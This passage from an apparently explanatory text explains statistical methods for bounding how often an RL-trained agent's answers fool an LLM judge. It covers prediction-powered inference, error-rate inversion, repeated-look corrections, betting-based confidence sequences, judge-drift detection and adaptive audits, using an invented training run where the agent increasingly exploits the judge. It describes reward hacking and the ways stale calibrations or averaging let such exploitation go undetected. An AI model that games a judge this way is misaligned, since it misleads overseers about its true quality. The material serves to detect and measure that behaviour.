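The audit at A supports a limit of 15.0 points on the average gap, with 95% confidence, for one planned look at a checkpoint chosen beforehand. If the developers drew the 400 prompts from the training set, the limit applies to that set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider range of similar questions, and the two can differ noticeably. An agent may well do better on questions it trained on than on new ones. Developers who want a limit for users' questions have to draw the audit prompts from those questions.

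The limit also depends on how the policy produces its answers. The sampling temperature, which sets how often a language model departs from its most probable words, changes the probability of every answer, so an audit at one temperature gives no bound at another. An audit of single answers also gives no bound if the finished product draws 16 answers and delivers the one the judge scores highest. That selection favours answers the judge overrates, so the developers would have to audit the delivered answers.

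## Using judge scores to save human labels

Judge scores cost far less than human labels, so developers can score 100,000 answers from a checkpoint and audit only a few hundred. The scores alone would give a precise estimate of the average judge score, which can differ from true reward. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) repeated an evaluation with 50 random seeds, and none of the 95% confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores contained the true quality. But combining the scores with random audits can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate true reward.

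### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels to correct the judge's average instead of discarding it. At checkpoint A of the invented run, the method works as follows:

1. The judge scores 100,000 answers from A and passes 90% of them.
2. Auditors label a separate random sample of 400 answers from A, which the judge also scores. The judge passes 48 wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so its average error is 12 points.
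3. The developers subtract the error from the average and estimate that 78% of A's answers are correct.

With $N$ scored answers and $n$ audited ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{R}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat{R}_j - R_j).$$

Both averages are uncertain, and because the samples are independent, their variances add. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}-R)}{n}}.$$

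At A, the standard error is 1.6 points, and almost all of it comes from the 400 audits. Without the judge, the same 400 labels would give a standard error of 2.1 points.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on a normal approximation. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a version without it, which divides the permitted chance of error between the two averages. If the developers allow a 1% chance of error for the judge's average and 4% for the audits, exact binomial bounds show that the judge passes at least 89.8% of A's answers and that at most 15.2% are false passes. At least 74.6% are therefore correct, whereas the 400 labels alone would give a lower limit of 74.3%. At the reference policy, the same procedure raises the limit from 60.9% to 62.3%.

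### Why a bad judge does not invalidate the estimate

The judge's expected score minus its expected error equals the expected true reward, however bad the judge is. A judge that passed every answer from A would have an average score of 100% and an average error of 22 points, and the estimate would still be 78%. Erratic errors widen the interval without biasing the estimate.

This requires the scored and audited answers to come from the same checkpoint, prompts and sampling settings, and the auditors to choose theirs at random. The developers must also finalize the judge independently of the audit. If they revise its instructions until it agrees with the 400 labels, its errors will be smaller on those answers than on others. Training the agent against the judge doesn't cause this problem, as long as the developers freeze both before drawing the audit sample.

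Reusing an old audit violates the first condition. If the developers scored answers from checkpoint B but subtracted the 5-point error measured on the reference policy, they would estimate that 91% of B's answers are correct, when the true figure is 60%.

### Exploitation shrinks the saving

With unlimited judge scores, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's error on the audited answers. Each label is then worth

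$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}-R)}$$

ordinary labels. At the reference policy, the variance of correctness is 0.2275 and the variance of the judge's error is 0.0475, so each label does the work of about 4.8. At A the variances are 0.1716 and 0.1056, and each label does the work of only 1.6.

Plain subtraction can do worse than ignoring the judge if the judge's scores have little to do with correctness. A later refinement avoids this by giving the scores a weight between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (using them fully). *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a formula for the best weight. In the invented run, with unlimited judge scores, the best weight equals the share of passed answers that are correct, which is one minus the hacked share.

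| Invented run | Judge agrees with auditors | Worth of a label, plain subtraction | Best weight | Worth of a label, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 95% | 4.79 | 0.93 | 4.90 |
| Checkpoint A | 88% | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| Checkpoint B | 64% | 1.04 | 0.63 | 1.07 |

At B the judge passes nearly every answer, so its verdicts barely separate correct answers from wrong ones. The developers therefore need almost as many human labels as they would without a judge, at the point where they most need to know how bad the policy is.

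These savings apply to estimates of the share of correct answers. Extra judge scores barely improve estimates of the exploitation gap, because each audit already measures the judge's error directly. Even with the best weight, unlimited extra scores would reduce the variance of the estimated gap by less than 3% at any of the three policies. A developer who wants a limit tighter than 15.0 points on the gap at A has to collect more human labels.

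### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that the weakness is not specific to this method. They consider every unbiased estimator that uses pass-or-fail scores and labels from random samples, without modelling how either depends on the prompt. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's score and the true one, no such estimator can make a label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

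ordinary labels. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct. A label is then worth at most two. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, restate the result in terms of labels saved: unless the judge is more accurate than the evaluated model, developers still need at least half as many labels as they would without it.

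The judge in the invented run is more accurate than the agent at all three policies, so the limit of two does not apply, and a value of 4.8 at the reference policy is possible. For this case, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of $2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the evaluated model's and is at most 1. At the reference policy, the judge makes 5 mistakes per hundred answers and the agent makes 35, so the limit is 14. The limit is 3.7 at A and 2.2 at B. The actual values are well below these limits.

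High agreement between a judge and human labels does not guarantee any saving. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge passes 90% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the true labels 82% of the time and its average score matches the model's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. The developers can't know that the average is right without human labels, and they need as many labels as they would without the judge.

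Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on two benchmarks, using language models available in 2024. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, a label combined with judge scores was worth less than two labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, a label was never worth two with GPT-4 as the judge. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped on MMLU, but a label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

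The judge can also help choose which answers to audit. A common design labels an answer more often when the judge is uncertain about it, and weights each label to correct for its chance of selection. Zhou and colleagues show how this can backfire in a test that compares two versions of a model and stops once the evidence is conclusive. If the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a question correctly, the design rarely labels that question. A label showing the opposite would then have a very large weight, so the test has to allow for such a label even if none occurs. Training against a judge makes such confident mistakes more likely. Zhou and colleagues' own design labels each question at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than the alternatives, both in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.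 In the simulations, the common design needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

### Inverting the judge's error rates

Another method estimates how often the judge passes correct and wrong answers, and works backwards from its overall pass rate. Let $t$ be the fraction of correct answers that the judge passes, $f$ the fraction of wrong answers that it passes, and $\theta$ the share of correct answers. The pass rate $p$ is $t\theta + f(1-\theta)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

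$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical testing, where it is used to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. At the reference policy, $t$ is 100%, $f$ is 5 in 35 (14%), and $p$ is 70%, so the formula gives 65%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is attractive because the judge's error rates might stay the same when the agent's skill changes. Suppose training raised the share of correct answers to 78% and the judge still passed 14% of the wrong ones. The judge's pass rate would be 81%, and correcting it with the old error rates would give exactly 78%. Subtracting the old 5-point error instead would give 76%. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by changing the share of positive labels in the calibration data, the labelled examples they used to estimate the judge's errors. Rogan–Gladen's bias stayed below 0.7 points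 on average, while the bias of their own method, which converts each judge score to an expected label, reached 14 points in either direction.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) turns the inversion into a hypothesis test for certifying a model. The test estimates the judge's error rates from a small dataset with human labels, and combines them with the judge's verdicts on a large dataset without human labels. The developers choose a tolerance $\alpha$ for the failure rate, and the test certifies the model only if the data would be unlikely under a true failure rate of $\alpha$ or more.

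Let $r_w$ and $r_c$ be the fractions of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects. A failure rate of $\alpha$ would produce a rejection rate of

$$\alpha' = r_c + (r_w - r_c)\,\alpha.$$

The model passes if the judge's actual rejection rate is below $\alpha'$ by a sufficient margin. For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a model, the margin is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \alpha^2\,\frac{r_w(1-r_w)}{n_w} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}}.$$

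Here $n_J$ is the number of judge-labelled answers, and $n_w$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-labelled set. The last two terms account for uncertainty in the error rates, which more judge verdicts do not reduce.

Suppose the developers want to certify that fewer than 25% of A's answers are wrong, using the same 400 audits and 100,000 judge scores. In the audits, the judge rejects 40 of the 88 wrong answers and none of the correct ones, so $r_w$ is 45% and $r_c$ is zero. A failure rate of 25% would produce a rejection rate of 11.4%. After subtracting the margin of 2.2 points, the test certifies A only if the judge rejects fewer than 9.2% of answers. The judge rejects 10%, so the test does not certify A, although the true failure rate is 22%. Prediction-powered inference with the same normal approximation gives a lower limit of 75.3% correct, which is just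 enough to certify A.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the chance of wrong certification to the chosen level plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe the error control as guaranteed for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may not hold when there are very few labels or failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on three real datasets. In Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small language models classified comments as toxic or not. SafeRLHF tests the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers. Llama models acted as judges. The rate of wrong certifications stayed near or below the 5% target. With a reliable judge, the test certified acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone did, but with a poor judge it could do worse. By the condition they derive,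 human labels alone would do better at A. Prediction-powered tests were usually more powerful than theirs, and neither matched a test given the judge's true error rates. They prefer their method mainly because it shows how reliable the judge is on each kind of answer.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than inversion in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. Inversion divides by $t-f$, so when the judge passes wrong answers almost as often as correct ones, small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. They compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals from inversion averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide,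 which is almost useless. Those from plain prediction-powered inference averaged 35 to 44 points, and those from the weighted version 27 to 30.

### Stale error rates

The inversion could still save labels if developers estimated the error rates once and reused them for every checkpoint. That requires the judge to pass the same fraction of wrong answers throughout training. In the invented run, that fraction rises from 14% to 55% at A and 90% at B, because training favours the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

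| Invented run | Wrong answers passed | Correct: true | Correct: estimated with the old 14% | Gap: true | Gap: estimated with the old 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 14% | 65% | 65% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Checkpoint A | 55% | 78% | 88% | 12 points | 1.7 points |
| Checkpoint B | 90% | 60% | 95% | 36 points | 0.7 points |

At B, the old rates give an estimate of 95% correct, but the true figure is 60%. The estimated gap also shrinks as the true gap grows, because the formula counts almost all of the increase in pass rate as skill. With enough old labels and new judge scores, the confidence interval around 95% would be very narrow.

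A judge's error rates can differ greatly between models even when neither was trained against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, $t-f$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics questions, the values for that judge were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. In one comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

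Fiedler recommends checking the difference in $t-f$ before sharing error rates, but warns that a confidence interval containing zero is not enough to justify sharing them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an extension that estimates separate error rates for different kinds of answer, which can handle a judge that is better on some kinds than others. However, this extension can't supply an error rate for a kind of false pass that first appears after the developers collected the labels.

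### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing an old calibration on each new policy before relying on it. They fit a function $f(S)$ that converts a judge score $S$ into the expected trusted label, using labelled answers from a base policy. For a new policy, they collect a small random sample of trusted labels $R$ and test whether the average of $R - f(S)$ is zero. If it is, the calibrated scores give the right average for that policy. If the test rejects a zero average, the developers should recalibrate or refuse to report an absolute level of quality.

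Their benchmark used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, and five policies that each answered every prompt. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model that deliberately gave confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. All the new policies passed the test except the deliberately unhelpful one, which failed because the calibrated scores overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

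This failure was large and easy to detect. The researchers designed the unhelpful policy to break the calibration, and none of the policies had trained against the judge. The trusted labels also came from a language model, GPT-5, so the benchmark does not show how well the test would detect errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge.

Passing the test shows only that the labels did not reveal a problem, which is weaker than a bound. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. In the invented run, calibration at the reference policy would convert each pass from the judge to 0.93, since 65 of every 70 answers the judge passes there are correct. At A, this overestimates the share of correct answers by 5.6 percentage points. With 100 labels and a 5% chance of a false alarm, A would still pass the test more than half the time.

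Landesberg and Narayan note that even when the average error is zero, the calibration may be too generous for one group of answers and too harsh for another. They suggest checking the errors separately at different score levels.

The developers can use the test labels to compute a bound directly. If the 100 labels at A showed an average overestimate of 5.6 points, the developers could state with about 95% confidence that the true average overestimate is at most 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from the calibrated average gives a lower limit on the share of correct answers, even if the old calibration no longer holds. This is prediction-powered inference again, with the calibrated score in place of the raw one, and it needs fresh labels for every checkpoint.

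## Keeping the bound valid while training continues

The limit of 15.0 points at checkpoint A holds for one planned look at a checkpoint chosen beforehand, but developers who follow a training run look many times. Suppose they audit 20 checkpoints, with 400 fresh labels at each, and compute a 95% limit for each. If each limit has a 5% chance of being too low and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 checkpoints it is 99.4%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, warn of the same effect when companies re-evaluate a product on every new batch of data. If a company compares each interval with a tolerance, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches certainty as the number of batches grows.

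Each limit on its own is still wrong at most 5% of the time, but that guarantee does not cover decisions that depend on the whole set, such as when developers keep training until some checkpoint's limit falls below a target.

### Dividing the permitted error

The simplest repair uses the same rule as the limit on the gap's growth: the chance that any of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5% over 20 checkpoints, the developers allow each limit an error probability of 0.25%. Hoeffding's bound at checkpoint $k$ becomes

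$$g_k \le \hat{p}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(20/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At A, this raises the Hoeffding limit from 18.1 to 20.7 points and the exact binomial limit from 15.0 to 17.2. All 20 limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence. The increase is modest because the margin depends on the number of checkpoints only through a logarithm. Auditing 800 answers per checkpoint instead of 400 would restore the original Hoeffding margin.

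This rule does not require the audits to be independent of one another. Developers may even adjust training based on earlier audit results, as long as they freeze each checkpoint before drawing its audit sample.

If nobody knows how many checkpoints there will be, the developers can give each one a smaller share than the last, so that the shares never add up to more than $\delta$. One such schedule is

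$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta_k = \delta.$$

Neighbouring terms in the sum cancel because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}$. An audit with 48 false passes in 400 would give a Hoeffding limit of 18.8 points at the first checkpoint, 22.6 at the 20th and 26.5 at the 1,000th. The developers must fix the schedule in advance. Otherwise they could save the largest share for whichever audit turned out to need it.

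### The checkpoint with the best audit

Developers often keep the checkpoint that scored best, which makes its audit look better than it should. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true gap of 12 points. Their audits of 400 answers each will scatter around 12%, and the lowest will typically be near 9%, or 36 false passes. The ordinary 95% limit for 36 in 400 is 11.7 points, which is below the true gap. The chosen checkpoint's limit is too low whenever any of the 20 limits is, which happens about 64% of the time.

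Dividing the error also solves this problem, because if all the limits hold, so does the limit for whichever checkpoint the developers pick, however they choose it. With an error probability of 0.25%, 36 false passes give a limit of 13.7 points. Alternatively, the developers can use the 20 audits only to choose a checkpoint, and then draw a new audit sample from it. Because the new sample wasn't used in the choice, it supports an ordinary 95% limit.

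### Betting against a hypothesis

Dividing the error over checkpoints still requires a fixed number of labels at each one. Developers may prefer to check the limit after every label and stop as soon as it is low enough, which they can do by treating the audit as a series of bets.

To show that A beats the reference policy, the developers have to disprove the hypothesis that the gap is 25 points or more. A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each label that the answer will not be a false pass. If it is not, the capital grows by 20%. If it is, the capital shrinks by 60%. At a gap of exactly 25 points these bets are fair, since $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 1$, and at any larger gap the bettor loses on average. Six labels might go as follows:

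| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False pass? | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Capital | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

A large capital is evidence against the hypothesis, because a bettor seldom gets rich on unfavourable bets. In general, with $Z_i = 1$ for a false pass and 0 otherwise, the capital after $n$ labels in a bet against a gap of $m$ or more is

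$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(m-Z_i)\bigr).$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.25 and the size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, is always 0.8. The size may change from label to label, but the bettor must choose it before seeing the label and must never risk more than the whole capital. Statisticians call $W_n$ a test supermartingale because it starts at 1, never becomes negative, and on average never rises if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence. It is also never negative, and its expected value under the hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

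Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever becomes large when the hypothesis is true:

$$\Pr(W_n \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } n) \le \delta.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor quits on first reaching 20. No quitting strategy can make unfavourable bets profitable, so the expected final capital is at most 1. If the bettor reached 20 more than one time in 20, the expected capital would exceed 1. The developers can therefore check the capital after every label and reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence if the capital ever reaches 20. At A's true rate of 12%, reaching 20 would typically take about 60 labels.

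To get a limit instead of a yes-or-no answer, the developers run a separate bet against every candidate value of $m$, using the same labels. The limit at any time is the highest value whose bet has not yet reached 20. It can be too low only if the bet against the true gap has reached 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening. These limits form a confidence sequence, meaning that they all hold together with at least 95% confidence, however often the developers check them. Hsu and Shekhar build their intervals this way.

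The freedom to stop costs some precision. A bettor who does not know how far the true rate lies below $m$ can split the initial capital evenly among bets suited to every lower rate. With that strategy, the 48 false passes in 400 labels at A give these limits:

| What the 95% confidence covers | Upper limit on the gap | Lower limit on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One planned look at A | 15.0 points | 75.0% |
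| One planned look at each of 20 checkpoints | 17.2 points | 72.8% |
| Any number of looks at A | 17.4 points | 72.6% |
| Any number of looks at each of 20 checkpoints | 19.2 points | 70.8% |

For the last row, each bet must reach 400 instead of 20. Even that limit shows that A beats the reference policy's 65%.

### A limit on the average is not a limit on the present

Many confidence sequences for a mean remain valid when the distribution changes, but they then cover the average over the labels so far. A single sequence run through all of training, with each new checkpoint's labels added to the earlier ones, would therefore limit the average gap over those labels rather than the gap at the latest checkpoint. Suppose nine checkpoints have a gap of 5 points and the tenth has 36, like checkpoint B. With equal numbers of labels from each, the average gap is 8.1 points. A limit of 10 points on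 that average would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the tenth checkpoint. In principle, the average over ten checkpoints could be 10 points even if the last had a gap of 100.

If the policy changes, the bets described above support an even weaker conclusion. A bet against a gap of 25 points is unfavourable only while the current policy's gap is at least 25. If the capital reaches 20, the developers can conclude only that at least one of the audited policies had a gap below 25 points. If the first checkpoint's true gap were 5 points, the capital in the example would typically reach 20 after about 24 labels, all from that checkpoint. The rejection would still stand after training raised the gap to 36.

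Merad and colleagues describe how this averaging delays an alarm. Their software monitors a deployed system by computing a lower confidence bound on its average risk over all batches, and sounds an alarm when the bound exceeds a threshold. After a long stable history, each bad batch moves the average less, so a deterioration takes longer to detect. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, there is no sampling error, and the risk rises from 5 to 36 points. The average exceeds the threshold at the second bad batch if the rise follows nine stable batches, and at the 18th if it follows 90.

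They suggest averaging only over a recent window. This speeds up the alarm, but a window of three checkpoints with values of 5, 5 and 36 points would still average 15.3. A limit on the current checkpoint needs labels from that checkpoint alone. So each time the developers freeze a checkpoint, they have to start new bets with a capital of 1 and give those bets a share of the total error probability.

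### Betting on whether the judge has changed

A single sequence of bets can safely run through all of training if it tests the hypothesis that something has stayed the same. Li's method, which helps a company tell whether its product has got worse or the judge has changed, uses bets on the difference between the judge's score and the human label on each rescored anchor. While the judge stays the same, the average difference is a known constant. Each criterion in the judge's rubric has two bets, one that the difference will be above that constant and one that it will be below, so five criteria need ten bets. The anchor alarm sounds only when a bet reaches 100, which limits the total chance of a false alarm to 10%.

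A second set of bets monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every answer, and the strong judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap one's errors. The product alarm sounds when there is strong evidence that the corrected scores have fallen below their usual level for some criterion and topic. A stricter judge also lowers these scores, so Li uses a guard window, which is a set number of items after the product alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds first or during this window, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

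Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers with human ratings, in simulated streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the 300th. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. As Li acknowledges, this was not a hard test of attribution. The new judge was more lenient, so it raised scores, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

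A harder test gave the same judge a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse. The method is designed to flag the judge whether or not the product got worse, because the product scores cannot be trusted once the judge has changed. With a guard window of 300 answers, it flagged the judge in 110 runs and wrongly flagged the product in the other ten. With a window of 50, it wrongly flagged the product in 29. On Li's text summaries, the strict prompt lowered scores more, and the method flagged the judge in all 120 runs with the wider window.

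Li compared the anchor bets with a common industry practice, which applies an ordinary significance test to a rolling window of recent differences after every new anchor score. When nothing changed, this test gave false alarms in 75% of HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the anchor bets. An older change detector, with its threshold set on 60 streams without changes, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected only 8% of the judge replacements.

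The guarantee covers one kind of mistake, blaming the judge when it has not changed. The probability of this is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Li's conclusion also describes a guarantee against the opposite mistake, blaming the product for a change in the judge, but the theorem about that mistake gives no numerical limit. It shows that the mistake requires the product alarm to sound before the anchor alarm by more than the guard window, and that more anchors, more frequent rescoring or a wider window make this less likely. With 50 anchors, one rescoring per 20 answers and a window of 50, the method blamed the product for an artificial drop in the judge's scores in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs.

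The method also has less power to detect a judge that changes on only one topic, because it pools all the anchors. Like any method that uses anchors, it does not limit the false passes among an agent's new answers.

### Choosing audits as labels arrive

To limit those false passes, the developers have to audit answers, and they can choose which ones to audit as they go. Suppose that 20% of A's answers look suspicious, and that 40% of the suspicious answers and 5% of the others are false passes, for an overall rate of 12%. For every 1,000 answers, auditing half of the suspicious ones and a tenth of the others takes 180 labels and finds about 44 false passes. The raw rate among audited answers would then be 24%, twice the true rate.

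Dividing each finding by its probability of selection removes this bias. The 40 suspicious false passes count for 2 each and the four ordinary ones for 10 each, which makes 120 per 1,000 answers. Predictions of the labels can reduce the random error further. Let $q_t$ be the probability of auditing answer $t$, let $A_t$ be 1 if the developers audit it and 0 if not, and let $f_t$ be a prediction, made in advance, of whether it is a false pass. Each answer then contributes

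$$f_t + \frac{A_t}{q_t}(Z_t - f_t).$$

On average, $A_t/q_t$ equals 1, so the predictions cancel and leave the false-pass rate, even if the predictions are bad. This holds however the developers use earlier labels to choose $q_t$. They can audit a type of answer more often after finding false passes in it, as long as they set the probability before seeing the current label and use it to select answers at random.

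They must also know the probability of selection. If they had audited a tenth of the ordinary answers but believed it was a fifth, the weighted rate in the example would be 10% instead of 12%. The probability must also be above zero. If they never audited ordinary answers, the weighted rate would be 8%, and they could not tell from the labels that a third of the false passes were missing. For one-sided claims, Zhou and colleagues prove a slightly weaker condition, which is that every item whose label could count against the claim needs some chance of selection.

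A selection probability barely above zero keeps the bound valid but forces smaller bets. When each audited false pass counts as 1, a bet against a gap of 25 points can be as large as 1.33 without risking more than the whole capital. If some false passes count as 10, the largest safe bet without predictions is about 0.10, and if some count as 100, it is 0.01. Hsu and Shekhar show that small selection probabilities slow the growth of capital for this reason. In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes beat more elaborate rules.

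*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive audits with a confidence sequence. The method audits uniformly until it has about 30 labels. It then learns from past audits how uncertain the human label is for each kind of item, and sets the audit probability in proportion to that uncertainty, with a fixed minimum. It also learns how much weight to give the language-model judges' scores.

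They tested it on three datasets with existing human labels, using GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. The table gives the average number of human labels needed for a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with the best existing method they tested.

| Dataset | Quantity estimated | Gao and colleagues | Best existing method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often DeepSeek V4 Pro agrees with human preferences | about 870 | about 1,100 | 21% |
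| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines that are misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

In their simulations, with uniform audits for every method, their method needed 36% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered betting to reach a width of 7 points. The two methods differed both in how they used the judges' scores and in how they bet, so this reduction has more than one cause. When every method used the same set of betting strategies, results were similar if the predictions were well calibrated, and their method needed fewer labels if they were not. Replacing uniform audits with learned ones reduced the labels needed by 10% at a width of 6 points. Auditing where the judges were uncertain was no better than auditing uniformly, and auditing where they disagreed with each other was much worse.

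The guarantee assumes nothing about the judges' accuracy, but it does assume that the items are drawn independently from a fixed population and that the human labels contain no errors. The experiments met the first condition because Gao and colleagues drew items at random from fixed datasets. During training, the method can therefore limit the gap at one frozen checkpoint, but developers would have to restart it at the next.

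### Deciding whether an update helped

Developers may care less about the size of the gap than about whether the latest round of training made the agent better. Zhou and colleagues designed a test to decide this. It scores each prompt in a fixed pool as 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. The developers choose a tolerance, and the test classifies the update as "improved" if the change is above the tolerance, "worsened" if it is below minus the tolerance, and "negligible" if it is in between. With a tolerance of 5 points, the correct classification in the invented run would be "improved" for A compared with the reference policy (up 13 points) and "worsened" for B compared with A (down 18 points).

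The test runs four bets on the same labels. One is that the change is above the whole tolerance range, and another is that it is below the whole range. The other two are that the change is below the top of the range and that it is above the bottom, and both must succeed before the test declares the update negligible. Whatever the true change, a wrong verdict requires at least one of two unfavourable bets to succeed. Each bet therefore has to reach 40 instead of 20, which keeps the total chance of a wrong verdict at 5% whenever labelling stops.

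The number of labels the test uses depends heavily on how close the change is to the tolerance and how accurate the judge is. In simulations with 3,000 prompts, any of which might need a label, the test used between 128 and 1,535 labels per decision. It used the most when the improvement was only 2 points above the tolerance and the judge was right 84% of the time. With a judge that was right 99.9% of the time, the same decision took 518 labels.

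Zhou and colleagues also replayed real updates. On EVOUNA, a dataset of answers from question-answering systems that people have marked right or wrong, uniform sampling without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels as their method on average. On MMLU-Pro, with the official answer key in place of human labels and Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it needed 5.4 times as many. Uniform sampling with the judge's predictions needed only 1.36 times as many, so most of the saving on MMLU-Pro came from using the judge. No method made a wrong decision in any of these replays.

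The 5% error applies to one update, evaluated on one fixed pool with correct labels. For a long series of updates, Zhou and colleagues suggest procedures that limit the expected share of false rejections among all rejected hypotheses. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of any mistake, which would require dividing the error probability as before. Small losses can also accumulate even when every verdict is correct. With a tolerance of 5 points, ten successive updates could each lose 4 points of accuracy and be judged negligible, while the agent loses 40 points overall. Comparing every checkpoint with the same reference policy, rather than with the previous checkpoint, would reveal the loss.

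## Extending the bound to a policy not yet audited

Every limit so far applies to a policy whose answers the auditors have already labelled. Auditors can instead audit the reference policy once and limit how much worse a nearby policy can be. This requires a measure of how far the nearby policy has moved from the reference. The measure needs no human labels, because both policies are language models and the developers can compute the probability each one assigns to any answer.

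### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The likelihood ratio of an answer is how many times more probable it is under the new policy $\pi$ than under the reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaging over the new policy's answers gives the same result as averaging over the reference policy's answers with each one weighted by its ratio. Let $Z$ be 1 for a false pass and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ be an average under the reference policy. When the judge never rejects a correct answer, the new gap is

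$$g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_0[w\,Z].$$

An audit of the reference policy provides information about $Z$, and the rest depends on $w$. Three common summaries of the ratios are total variation, KL divergence and chi-square divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_0|w-1|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln w],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_0[(w-1)^2].$$

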